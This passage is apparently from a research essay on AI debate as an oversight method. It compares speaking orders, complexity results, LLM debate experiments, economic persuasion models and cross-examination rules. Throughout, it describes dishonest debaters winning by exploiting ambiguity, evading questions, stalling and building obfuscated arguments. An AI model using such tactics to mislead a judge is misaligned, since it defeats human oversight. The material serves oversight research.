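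### A game with two meanings

To see what simultaneous statements change, suppose two debaters each make one statement about whether a new drug works. It doesn't, but the liar says it does and can defend either the claim that it relieves pain or the claim that it shortens the illness. The honest debater can disprove either claim but has room to address only one.

| | Honest debater disproves pain relief | Honest debater disproves shorter illness |
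|---|---|---|
| Liar claims pain relief | Honest debater wins | Liar wins |
| Liar claims shorter illness | Liar wins | Honest debater wins |

If the liar speaks first, the honest debater disproves the meaning the liar chose and wins. If the honest debater speaks first, the liar picks the other meaning and wins.

Suppose the debaters write simultaneously, and the liar claims pain relief with probability p. The honest debater wins with probability p by attacking pain relief and with probability 1 − p by attacking the other meaning. An honest debater who knows p will choose the attack that is more likely to win. The liar can limit that attack's chance of winning to one half only by setting p to one half. The same reasoning applies to the honest debater, so both choose each meaning with equal probability and each wins half the time.

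The simultaneous game is fair, but its verdict is right half the time, the same as when debaters alternate and a coin toss decides who speaks first. A better rule, like the one in the prime-counting debate, would require whoever makes a claim to say exactly what it means before the opponent replies.

A second simultaneous round would also solve the problem if the liar could not change its story. The honest debater would read the liar's choice after the first round and disprove it in the second. If there were only two meanings, the honest debater could disprove both in two rounds. But if the liar could keep inventing new meanings, the honest debater would always be one round behind. Precommitment prevents this, as it did in the pixel game.

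The example also shows why such games can be hard to learn. Suppose the liar has been claiming pain relief. The honest debater learns to attack that claim, the liar switches to the other meaning, the honest debater follows, and the liar switches back. If each learns only to beat the opponent's latest habit, they can keep repeating this cycle. Even debaters who have learned to randomise get noisy feedback, because the same statement wins some debates and loses others.

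### What one simultaneous round can settle

Complexity theory gives a more general account of what debaters lose when they cannot reply. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, studies games in which two players each move once, at the same time. The table of outcomes is too large to write down, but a short program can compute any entry. A single round of simultaneous debate has this form if the moves are the debaters' statements and the program is the judge.

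Fortnow and colleagues proved that estimating the outcome of such a game under best play is complete for the class promise-S₂P, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. S₂P lies inside the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the level an alternating debate reaches with two statements. One simultaneous round can therefore settle no more questions than one statement and a reply can, and probably fewer.

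If Alice is wrong and Bob speaks second, he needs to refute the particular statement she made. If they write at the same time, he needs one statement, or a random choice among several, that works against almost anything she might say. The drug question has no such statement, so a single simultaneous round cannot settle it.

### Debaters who answer the referee in private

In simultaneous debate, each debater's statement stays hidden from the other for only one round. Feige and Kilian studied a stricter form of secrecy in *Making games short* (1997), where two competing debaters each exchange messages with a referee and never see the opponent's messages with the referee. On the web page *Selected other publications*, Feige describes a problem in which two experts with unlimited computing power give conflicting advice to a referee with limited computing power, who has to decide whom to believe.

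*Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) sets out the rules and the main results. The referee is a polynomial-time algorithm that can make random choices. In each turn, it sends a debater a message and receives a reply. The protocol works for a type of problem if, on every question of that type, the debater arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that wins with high probability whatever the opponent does.

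If the debaters each take one turn, at the same time, these games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With any polynomial number of turns, they can decide exactly the problems in EXP, which are those an algorithm can solve in time 2^p(n), where n is the length of the question and p is a polynomial. Koller and Megiddo proved that the games cannot decide problems outside EXP, and Feige and Kilian later proved that every problem in EXP has such a game.

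| What each debater sees | Length | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Everything said so far | A polynomial number of alternating statements | PSPACE |
| Nothing from the opponent, and no questions from the judge | One statement each | promise-S₂P |
| Only its own messages with the referee | One question and answer each, in parallel | PSPACE |
| Only its own messages with the referee | A polynomial number of turns | EXP |

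EXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers expect it to be larger. If it is, a long debate with private messages can in theory settle more problems than a long public one. One of the hardest problems in EXP is working out who wins at chess on an arbitrarily large board, with no limit on the number of moves. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) gives the same comparison between the two classes, with PSPACE for games in which the players see everything and EXP for long games with private messages.

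Hiding the debaters' statements from each other does not produce this gain by itself. If each debater writes one statement without seeing the other's, and the referee asks no questions, the debate reaches only promise-S₂P. The single private exchange reaches PSPACE because the referee can choose its questions at random, and each debater must answer without knowing what the referee asked the other.

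Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, points out that one round of question and answer with a single expert cannot settle every PSPACE problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. One round is enough if a second expert argues for the other side. Gutoski also listed the power of games with a fixed number of turns, three or more, as an open question.

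These results are hard to apply to a human judge. Feige and Kilian's proof for EXP uses arithmetisation, which turns logical statements into polynomials so that a referee can test them at random points. A person judging an argument about a drug has no equivalent test. Private messages also prevent the debaters from pointing out each other's mistakes, so the judge has to find the contradictions between their accounts.

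### Tests with language models

Kenton and colleagues compared alternating and simultaneous debate directly in 2024. They used nine sets of two-choice questions with 128 questions from each:

- Three sets hid a text from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ, and a version of the science test GPQA with expert explanations.
- Five sets hid nothing: the general-knowledge test MMLU, TruthfulQA, the logic test PrOntoQA, school mathematics, and the standard version of GPQA.
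- One set, MMMU, combined text with images that everyone could see.

The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images. The standard debate had three simultaneous rounds and a limit of 150 words per statement. In the alternating version, Bob also saw what Alice had just written.

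The researchers found no significant difference between the two speaking orders. They had thought Bob might have an advantage because he could answer Alice's last argument but she could not answer his, but concluded that this asymmetry was unimportant. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one also made no significant difference.

That conclusion is reasonable for the accuracy of a judge who reads debates between untrained models. Someone who uses such debates to label answers can choose the more convenient format. Simultaneous rounds are faster because both debaters can write at once.

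But average accuracy can hide an advantage from speaking order. The researchers assigned the correct answer to either debater at random, so the average covers both orders. If the honest debater wins 65% of debates when speaking first and 85% when speaking second, the judge is right 75% of the time overall, the same as in a simultaneous debate where the honest debater wins 75%. In the four-pixel game without precommitment, accuracy averaged 59.7%, but it was 51.0% for one speaking order and 68.4% for the other. This gap matters in training, where the verdict becomes a reward, because a debater could earn more for its speaking position than for its arguments.

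The debaters also had to argue for an assigned answer, which is a form of precommitment. In the pixel game, precommitment reduced the advantage of moving second to about three points. An effect that small would be hard to detect with 128 questions per task, because if accuracy is around 75%, chance alone can shift the measured figure by seven or eight points in either direction.

The larger limitation is that Kenton and colleagues only prompted their debaters, so the models had never been rewarded for exploiting a late turn. Earlier honesty training may also have held back whichever debater had to defend the wrong answer. In the pixel game, by contrast, the debaters searched thousands of continuations for ways to beat the judge, and the order of moves mattered. A result from prompted models therefore cannot rule out an advantage that trained debaters would learn to use. Bob's early dominance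 in the 2026 DeepMind experiment may partly reflect such an advantage.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. A speaking order that helps debaters answer each other is of little use if the judge ignores the answers. In six of the 12 from TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer, much like the liar in the drug example.

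### The order in which the judge reads

Order still has some effect when debaters write at the same time, because one statement has to come first on the page. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, Alice's statement always appeared before Bob's, even when neither had seen the other's. The judges often favoured one position, and did so more strongly in debates than in consultancy or when answering directly.

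Khan and colleagues recommended judging every question twice with the order swapped, which doubles the work. When Kenton and colleagues ran a second debate for each question with the answers swapped, average accuracy did not change significantly and the results became slightly less variable. They concluded that assigning positions at random was enough. Random assignment is sound for measuring accuracy over many questions, but position can still bias the verdict on any single question.

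### A benchmark of speaking orders

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared the formats by how much better a debater does when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Suppose the judge gives the debater's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. The difference between the natural logarithms of these numbers is about 0.29, so the debater does better by telling the truth. A negative difference would mean that it does better by lying.

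This measure works differently in the two formats. In a simultaneous debate between two copies of the same model, the judge sees the same transcript no matter which copy the researcher counts as the one being tested. In an alternating debate, the truthful side may speak first or second, and the order changes the transcript.

The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems with plausible wrong answers that an AI model had written. The debaters were versions of Claude 3.5, some with a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. The judge was GPT-4o mini. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reported their results using a related score that avoids infinite values. A score of 2 is perfect, and 0 means that truth and falsehood are rewarded equally.

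| Format | 2 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating debate | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Simultaneous debate | 1.383 | 1.423 |

Neither the speaking order nor the number of turns had a significant effect. Alternation was ahead by 0.004 with two turns and behind by 0.057 with four. For comparison, the judge scored 1.235 without help, and the versions of consultancy scored between 0.283 and 0.367.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues caution that the problems may have been too easy to show a benefit from extra turns. The same caution applies to the speaking order, since a reply adds little when one statement is enough to show the error. The experiment was small, and its debaters were untrained. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in this benchmark and the 2024 study, and they may make better use of an opponent's mistakes.

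### Debaters trained to write simultaneously

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters and had them debate in two rounds. Both debaters spoke at the same time in each round, so they could reply to each other only in the second. The judge then read all four statements, with the debaters in random order.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts. During training, a debater wrote two alternative statements at each turn. The researchers continued the debate from each statement and rewarded it according to the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer.

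The models still learned when both debaters made their statements simultaneously. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 QuALITY questions. The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as they had at the start. The arguments that persuaded the trained judge also tended to persuade GPT-4o, which was not involved in the training.

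To find out how much the replies contributed, the researchers compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The consultants never saw each other's arguments. When the judge read both sides together, its accuracy was only two points lower than in a debate, where opponents could respond to each other. The judge was also as accurate after one round of debate, which allowed no replies, as after two. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that either the debaters were not refuting each other properly or the judge was not benefiting from their refutations.

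This may explain why changing the speaking order made so little difference in the other experiments. Alternation lets a debater reply sooner, which helps only if the replies affect the verdict. On QuALITY, most of the benefit came from the judge seeing the evidence for both answers. This finding may not apply to a long proof or a computer program, where the judge may need someone to point out the mistake.

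Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters only with simultaneous rounds, while the DeepMind researchers in 2026 used only alternating turns. The two experiments also differed in their tasks, models and judges, so comparing them cannot show whether simultaneous debate is harder to learn.

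## Formal models of a listener who can hear only a few arguments

Experiments with language models found little difference between speaking orders, but could not show when the order should matter. Economists have studied that question using formal models small enough that they can count every wrong verdict. They reach different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a speaker can say in one turn.

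### Five reports and time for two

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Five equally weighted facts each support one outcome or the other, and the correct outcome is the one supported by at least three. Two debaters know all five facts, and each wants its own outcome to win whether or not it is correct.

One of their examples concerns two television channels. An expert has written a report for each weekday, saying which channel has the better programmes that day. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B. Each can present only reports that favour their own channel, and neither can misquote a report. The listener has time for two reports in total.

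The five reports have 32 possible combinations of results. For each speaking order, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the judging rule that gives the fewest wrong verdicts across all 32.

| Who speaks | Wrong verdicts under the best rule |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with two reports | 4 |
| Both at the same time, with one report each | 5 |
| Alice first, then Bob, with one report each | 3 |

When Alice speaks alone, a listener who is persuaded by any two favourable reports is wrong in all ten cases where exactly two reports favour her. The listener does better by requiring either two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday or both Thursday's and Friday's. If at least three reports favour Alice, she always has such a pair. If only two do, they form such a pair in four of the ten cases, so the listener makes four mistakes instead of ten.

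When Alice speaks first and Bob replies, the best rule tells Bob which reports count as an answer:

| Alice presents | Bob wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

This rule gives the wrong result in three cases. Alice wrongly wins if only Monday and Tuesday favour her, because Bob has no answer to Monday. She also wrongly wins, for a similar reason, if only Wednesday and Thursday favour her. She wrongly loses if Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour her, because Bob can answer each of them.

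### What a reply reveals

Suppose that Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday favour channel A, so Alice should win. If she speaks first, she presents Tuesday. To win, Bob needs Wednesday or Friday, but both favour channel A, so he loses.

One of the best rules for simultaneous statements places the days in a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and Bob wins if his day is next to Alice's. If Alice can pick Tuesday or Wednesday, Bob can beat Tuesday with Monday and Wednesday with Thursday, but he has to choose before he knows which day she will pick. Both debaters have to guess, as in the dispute about the drug with two possible benefits, and the verdict is right half the time. Ten of the 32 cases depend on a guess like this, which is why the table shows five mistakes.

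The listener can also learn from a reply about reports that nobody presents. Suppose Alice presents Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday. Each side has presented one report, but Bob knew that Tuesday would have won, so the fact that he didn't present it means that it must favour channel A. Given this, Glazer and Rubinstein calculate a 75% probability that channel A is the right choice. In a simultaneous debate, the listener would learn much less about Tuesday from Bob's choice of Wednesday, because Bob would have made it without knowing that he needed Tuesday.

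The strength of a report therefore depends on which report it answers. Under the rule above, the Monday and Wednesday reports do not answer each other, so whichever one Alice presents first beats the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule contains a pair like this, even though all five reports are equally informative.

People seem to reason similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students which report would better answer a report for Tuesday, and about 69% chose Wednesday's over Thursday's. Skipping Wednesday looks like an admission that Wednesday favours the other side. The survey was small, and it does not show that people could apply a rule as complicated as the one in the table.

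Taking turns beats a single speaker by only one case in 32, and only under a well-designed rule. In another example, the facts concern education in five capital cities, and the listener expects a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. This simple rule produces seven mistakes, while listening to one debater under an equally simple rule produces four.

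A small change in what Alice may say prevents all of the listener's mistakes. She names three days she says favour channel A, and Bob wins only if he can present a report that contradicts her on one of them, so the listener reads at most one report. Glazer and Rubinstein set this version aside because they wanted to study how debaters counter one argument with another, but it makes a stronger case for turn-taking than their main result. As in the prime-counting debate, Alice commits to a large claim and Bob picks the weakest part of it.

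### Speakers with no limit on what they can show

*Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) removes the limit on how much a speaker can convey, and the advantage of taking turns disappears. In this model, nobody knows the truth at the start. Each speaker designs a study, which can be as vague or as conclusive as the speaker likes, and the listener sees every result, including those that hurt the speaker who designed the study. Later speakers can only add information.

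One of their examples shows how taking turns can leave the listener knowing less than if only the first speaker had spoken. Suppose the listener is 80% confident that a claim is true. The first speaker, if alone, would choose a study that leaves the listener either at 50% or certain that the claim is true. But a second speaker would respond to a belief of 50% with another study that moves it to either zero or two-thirds. To avoid this, the first speaker chooses a less informative study that leaves the listener either at two-thirds or certain, and the second speaker then adds nothing.

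This outcome would not hold if both speakers designed their studies at the same time. If the listener's belief were two-thirds, the first speaker would gain by revealing more, and the second could not respond. At every other uncertain belief, one of the speakers would gain by revealing more, so the listener would learn the truth. The listener also learns the truth if the speakers take turns in the opposite order.

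Li and Norman prove that simultaneous persuasion never has a less informative equilibrium than sequential persuasion if the speakers do not randomise and can tailor their studies to each other's, for example by retesting exactly the cases that tested positive in the other study. Without these conditions, taking turns can reveal more. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, also find that simultaneous disclosure permits full disclosure where sequential disclosure generally does not. They caution that speakers might not disclose everything if they would all prefer to reveal less.

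Rebuttals add almost nothing in this model. A speaker can say in its last turn anything it could have said earlier, so an extra turn can make a difference only for the speaker who opens the exchange. Li and Norman think courts and debates may still have good reason to allow rebuttals, but that the reason must be something their model leaves out, such as a limit on how complex a single argument can be. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener has such a limit.

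The loss of information in the example also depends on the speakers' interests not being exactly opposed. Li and Norman show that every equilibrium reveals the whole truth, in any speaking order, if at least one speaker would prefer full revelation whenever the listener is torn between two choices. Two debaters competing for a win-or-lose verdict on a yes-or-no question meet this condition. If the judge is at 50% and would choose Alice, Bob is sure to lose, but revealing everything would give him an even chance. *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (Wu, 2021) similarly proves that when two speakers have constant-sum payoffs, there is always an equilibrium in which they reveal the truth.

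### Experts who can prove nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make without direct penalty and the listener cannot check. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who consults two informed experts in turn, both of whom can claim anything. For example, two advisers might know the right budget for a project, but one would like to spend somewhat more and the other somewhat less.

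If each expert speaks only once, the decision maker never learns everything. Consulting a second expert doesn't help when both lean the same way, but it always helps when they lean in opposite directions, and allowing a rebuttal can then bring out the full truth. Rebuttal can be useful because an expert cannot prove everything in its last turn. A statement is credible because a lie might lead to a worse result for the expert, and the other expert's response can affect that result.

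The two advisers still share some of the decision maker's interests, since both would dislike a wildly wrong budget. Debaters who care only about winning share none, so their debate has to include something the judge can check. Otherwise, Alice and Bob could each make the same statements whether they were right or wrong, and each would want to win either way. They would play the same game whatever the truth was, so the verdict could not depend on the truth, however many turns they took.

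| Model | What a speaker can do in one turn | Effect of speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Present one true fact | Fewer mistakes than with simultaneous statements, under the best rule |
| Li and Norman | Run any study, without hiding the result | Never more informative than simultaneous studies, under the conditions above |
| Krishna and Morgan | Make any claim, without proof | A rebuttal can reveal everything if the experts have opposite biases |

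### Debates that reveal one feature at a time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model of this kind for AI debate. In it, the world is a long list of features, and a question is a formula that turns the features into an answer between 0 and 1. The debaters, who know every feature, choose their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time. After N turns each, the judge calculates the expected answer from the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to it does better. Debaters do not lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

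The pixel game inspired this model, and like the classifier in that game, the judge ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing what to reveal.

The length of the debate is decisive. If the answer depends on ten features and each debater has ten turns, the honest debater can reveal all ten without help, so the truth wins. With nine turns each, the verdict can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether ten machine parts are all flawless. They are, but the judge believes that flawless parts are extremely rare. The honest debater can show only nine of them, and the opponent talks about other things, so the judge still assumes that the tenth has a flaw and the opponent wins.

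In other debates, the judge's opinion is unstable until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, a single unseen switch can reverse the answer. A judge who expects most switches to be off will be confident after every turn but change sides each time a debater reveals another switch that is on.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Suppose a plan has a rare problem, and an equally rare circumstance fixes it. The judge expects neither, so at first they don't affect the judge's view of the plan. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the plan looks hopeless until the honest debater spends a turn revealing the fix. With enough such problems, or one that takes several turns to answer, the honest debater runs out of time.

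#### A warning sign that can miss failures

As in the pixel game, speaking second is never a disadvantage in a feature debate. Kovařík and Carey use this to test whether a debate is tracking the truth. If swapping the speaking order changes the rewards a great deal, it probably isn't. Suppose the judge settles on 0.8 when the debater arguing for a high answer speaks last, and on 0.4 when that debater speaks first. Any answer from 0.4 to 0.8 is then optimal, so wherever the truth lies, at least one optimal answer is off by 0.2 or more.

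In the debate about ten machine parts, the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever speaks first. A developer without an answer key could therefore detect some bad debates by checking whether the judge's answer changes with the speaking order, but an unchanged answer would not show that a debate was sound.

#### Weighing independent evidence

Speaking order makes no difference when each feature is an independent piece of evidence. The judge can then measure evidence in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces add up. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, one to about 73% and three to about 95%. Because the evidence adds up, each debater does best by presenting its strongest evidence, whatever the other does.

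The number of turns still matters. Suppose the evidence for a claim is one piece of strength 3 and four of strength 1, and the evidence against it is two pieces of strength 2. All the evidence together favors the claim by 7 to 4, which makes the claim about 95% likely.

| Turns for each debater | Evidence for | Evidence against | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
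| 3 | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 95% |

A second turn makes the verdict worse, because it completes the case against the claim while three of the five pieces of evidence for it remain unheard. A short debate favours whichever side can make its case in a few strong points. The judge can reduce this error if debaters present their strongest evidence first. Each later piece can then be no stronger than the previous one from the same debater, so the judge can tell when the trailing debater can no longer catch up.

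This model may describe the QuALITY debates fairly well, since the judges gained most from seeing quotations for both answers and little from replies. But nobody has tested whether the quotations work as independent evidence.

#### Claims that cover many features

Kovařík and Carey consider general claims critical to the success of debate, but the debaters in their model cannot make and defend them. Such claims would help in their hard cases. The honest debater could say that all ten parts are flawless and challenge the opponent to show a flaw. For the switches, the debaters could use repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate, and claim that the number of switches turned on in each half is odd or even. A debate about a thousand switches would then take about ten rounds, instead of up to a thousand turns for each debater.

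The judge would also have to draw a conclusion when the opponent fails to show a flaw. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, most of the value of a reply comes from the listener drawing such conclusions, but the judge in a feature debate never does.

### How well the assumptions fit AI debaters

Real judges have limited time and attention, and developers cap the length of statements, so Glazer and Rubinstein's model, which restricts what a speaker can convey, is more realistic than Li and Norman's, which does not. Developers also set the rewards in training, so they can easily give the debaters opposed interests.

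The debaters in Glazer and Rubinstein's model and in feature debates know the relevant facts and how the judge will react to them. In practice, two copies of an AI model may share blind spots, and both may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Debaters in training also have to learn the judge's standard from its verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that even the earlier work closest to its own, which studies debate as a repeated game, assumes that the payoff table is fixed and that equilibrium answers are correct.

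In some tasks the judge can check certain facts, such as the quotations in QuALITY debates or the output of a computer program. But a debater's explanation of what a quotation means is closer to cheap talk, unless the opponent can reduce the dispute to something the judge can verify.

Human judges probably fall between a listener who draws every possible inference and one who draws none. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Farina and colleagues in which people were not sceptical enough and partly neglected how others had selected the evidence. A judge who makes the same mistake may not notice that Bob has avoided Tuesday's report.

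Spreading an argument over several turns could also exploit a judge who is slow to change their mind. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a single speaker and a listener who moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one the evidence justifies. The speaker often gains by releasing information in stages, which never helps against a listener who updates correctly. The model has no opponent, so it does not show whether a second debater would cancel the gain.

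*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers a judge who ignores selection completely. The debaters choose between two answers in turn, seeing any earlier choices, and then present evidence for several rounds. All pieces of evidence are equally strong, except that those for the true answer are slightly stronger or slightly weaker than the rest. If two debaters chose opposite answers, this small difference would decide the verdict, so both choose the answer that is easier to support. They choose the true answer when its evidence is stronger, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, and the false answer when the evidence for the truth is weaker, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be right.

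With three debaters, the larger side always presents more evidence, so the debaters' slight preference decides the outcome regardless of how strong the evidence is. With two debaters and the same kind of judge, the outcome depends entirely on whether the truth is easier to defend than a lie, which is the central hope in the 2018 paper.

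## Questioning earlier copies of a debater

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI researchers tested whether the truth is easier to defend than a lie, with people playing the AI debaters. Alternating statements worked so badly that the team replaced them. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the failures and the new rules, including one that lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate.

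People can stand in for AI systems here because the incentives are similar. A physicist whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a layperson can get away with a lazy or wrong answer, and so can a model trained on people's ratings. Rules that keep experts honest in front of a non-expert might therefore work on AI systems too, and rules that clever people can exploit will probably fail with more capable machines.

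### Alternating statements between people

The team settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require a careful grasp of the concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

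In the first debates, the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many online crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with how well they did before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The crowdworkers rushed through the task, but even smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

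The theory assumes that an honest debater can point to the flaw in a false argument and keep the debate there until the judge sees it. In practice, dishonest debaters evaded questions. In a debate about the ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent did not want to answer, so they asked what varying density meant and added a question of their own. Other dishonest debaters ignored questions or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with, and the two sides often repeated their most persuasive points.

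A dishonest debater could also take control of the debate by choosing how to approach the problem. They would break it down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to spend the debate attacking such an argument than when they could present their own.

More attentive judges might not have helped. Barnes said on Filan's podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2021) that when two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics cannot tell which objection to pursue. The debaters can tell, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

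The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after spending at most ten minutes reading the debate and deciding. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and because checking for a large advantage takes fewer debates than measuring a small one. They never reported reaching it. Their second account of the work, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020), ends with a problem they could not fix: obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly locate.

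### Debating in rounds

The new rules divide a debate into rounds. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it:

1. Both debaters argue for their side at the same time. An argument consists of two to four supporting claims and has a limit of 250 characters, including the claim or objection it supports.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
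3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. If any challenged objections remain, the debate continues on one of them, which becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The debate ends when it reaches a set number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain. The judge decides the final round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

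When debaters write simultaneously, neither has an advantage from speaking first or last, and both can build a case as well as attack one. They can still reply to each other, because the objections come after the arguments.

The judge decides whether adding the objection makes the claim more accurate and helpful, and reads the earlier rounds only for context. The researchers tell the judge that exactly one debater is honest, so the judge can accept whatever both debaters agree on and look for evidence of a lie. This may be much easier than weighing two whole cases against each other.

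Both debaters might lie during training. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty would still be the best strategy, as long as an honest debater beats every dishonest one. They are less sure that debaters would learn to be honest. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater gains nothing by becoming slightly less dishonest.

The first version of these rules did not settle who chooses the objection for the next round. The researchers let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test harder. They later made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. If only one debater is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and recover them by winning, but a dishonest debater who keeps giving up points to change the subject never finds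 a mistake that would win them back.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had also switched to a scoring rule for uncertain claims that penalises overconfidence, because giving the win to whoever turns out to be closer rewards exaggeration. Suppose a statement is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the opponent says 99.99%. The opponent is closer, and so wins, 98% of the time. If the score is instead the natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to what actually happened, the opponent scores 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the statement is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, so honesty scores better on average.

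### An iceberg with two meanings

Dividing debates into rounds revealed another problem. Claims are often ambiguous out of context, and 250 characters leave little room to explain them.

In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement, the amount of water it pushes aside, increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean two things:

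| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would that make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Yes | No, because the escaped air no longer displaces any water |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the opponent claims to have meant only the ice. If the honest debater denies that the water would spill over, the opponent claims to have meant the ice and the air together. Each defence is sound, but no single meaning supports the whole argument. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

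The liar in the earlier drug example had the same advantage, because they could choose a meaning after seeing the attack. The judge cannot simply rule against ambiguous debaters, since an honest debater with so little space will be ambiguous too. If there were only two meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent intended. But "displacement" has several meanings of its own, and the judge may run out of time before the debaters have ruled out all but one.

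### Asking a copy that does not know what comes next

Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. That proved hopeless, because nobody can list the answers to every question an opponent might think of. In a conversation with Barnes, Chelsea Voss suggested the solution of asking a version of the debater that does not know what happened later.

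The researchers call this cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can choose that statement and put a question of up to 200 characters to the copy, which answers in up to 200 characters. The opponent can then show the exchange to the judge in place of an argument. With a language model, restoring an earlier copy can be as simple as leaving the later messages out of the text the model receives. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same word in 2026 for a different protocol, in which one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step.)

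In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask the copy whether "displacement" means that of the ice alone or of the ice and the air together. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If it says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it says the ice and the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy answers at random, the honest debater can repeat the question and show the judge two contradictory answers.

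The copy could also refuse to give a clear answer. The honest debater would then rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge the evasion. Barnes and colleagues hope that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true will struggle to rely on it later. They admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Counting primes gives a simpler example. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5, and two between 5 and 10. A copy has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the debater has counted 5 twice, and the honest debater can point out that the parts do not add up to the total. If it does not, the range contains only one prime, 7, and the honest debater can attack the claim that there are two.

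### What the judge has to read

Cross-examination takes place outside the debate that the judge reads. The rules let a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and show the judge one exchange of at most 400 characters. Many exchanges never need to reach the judge, because the honest debater uses the answers only to decide which claim to challenge.

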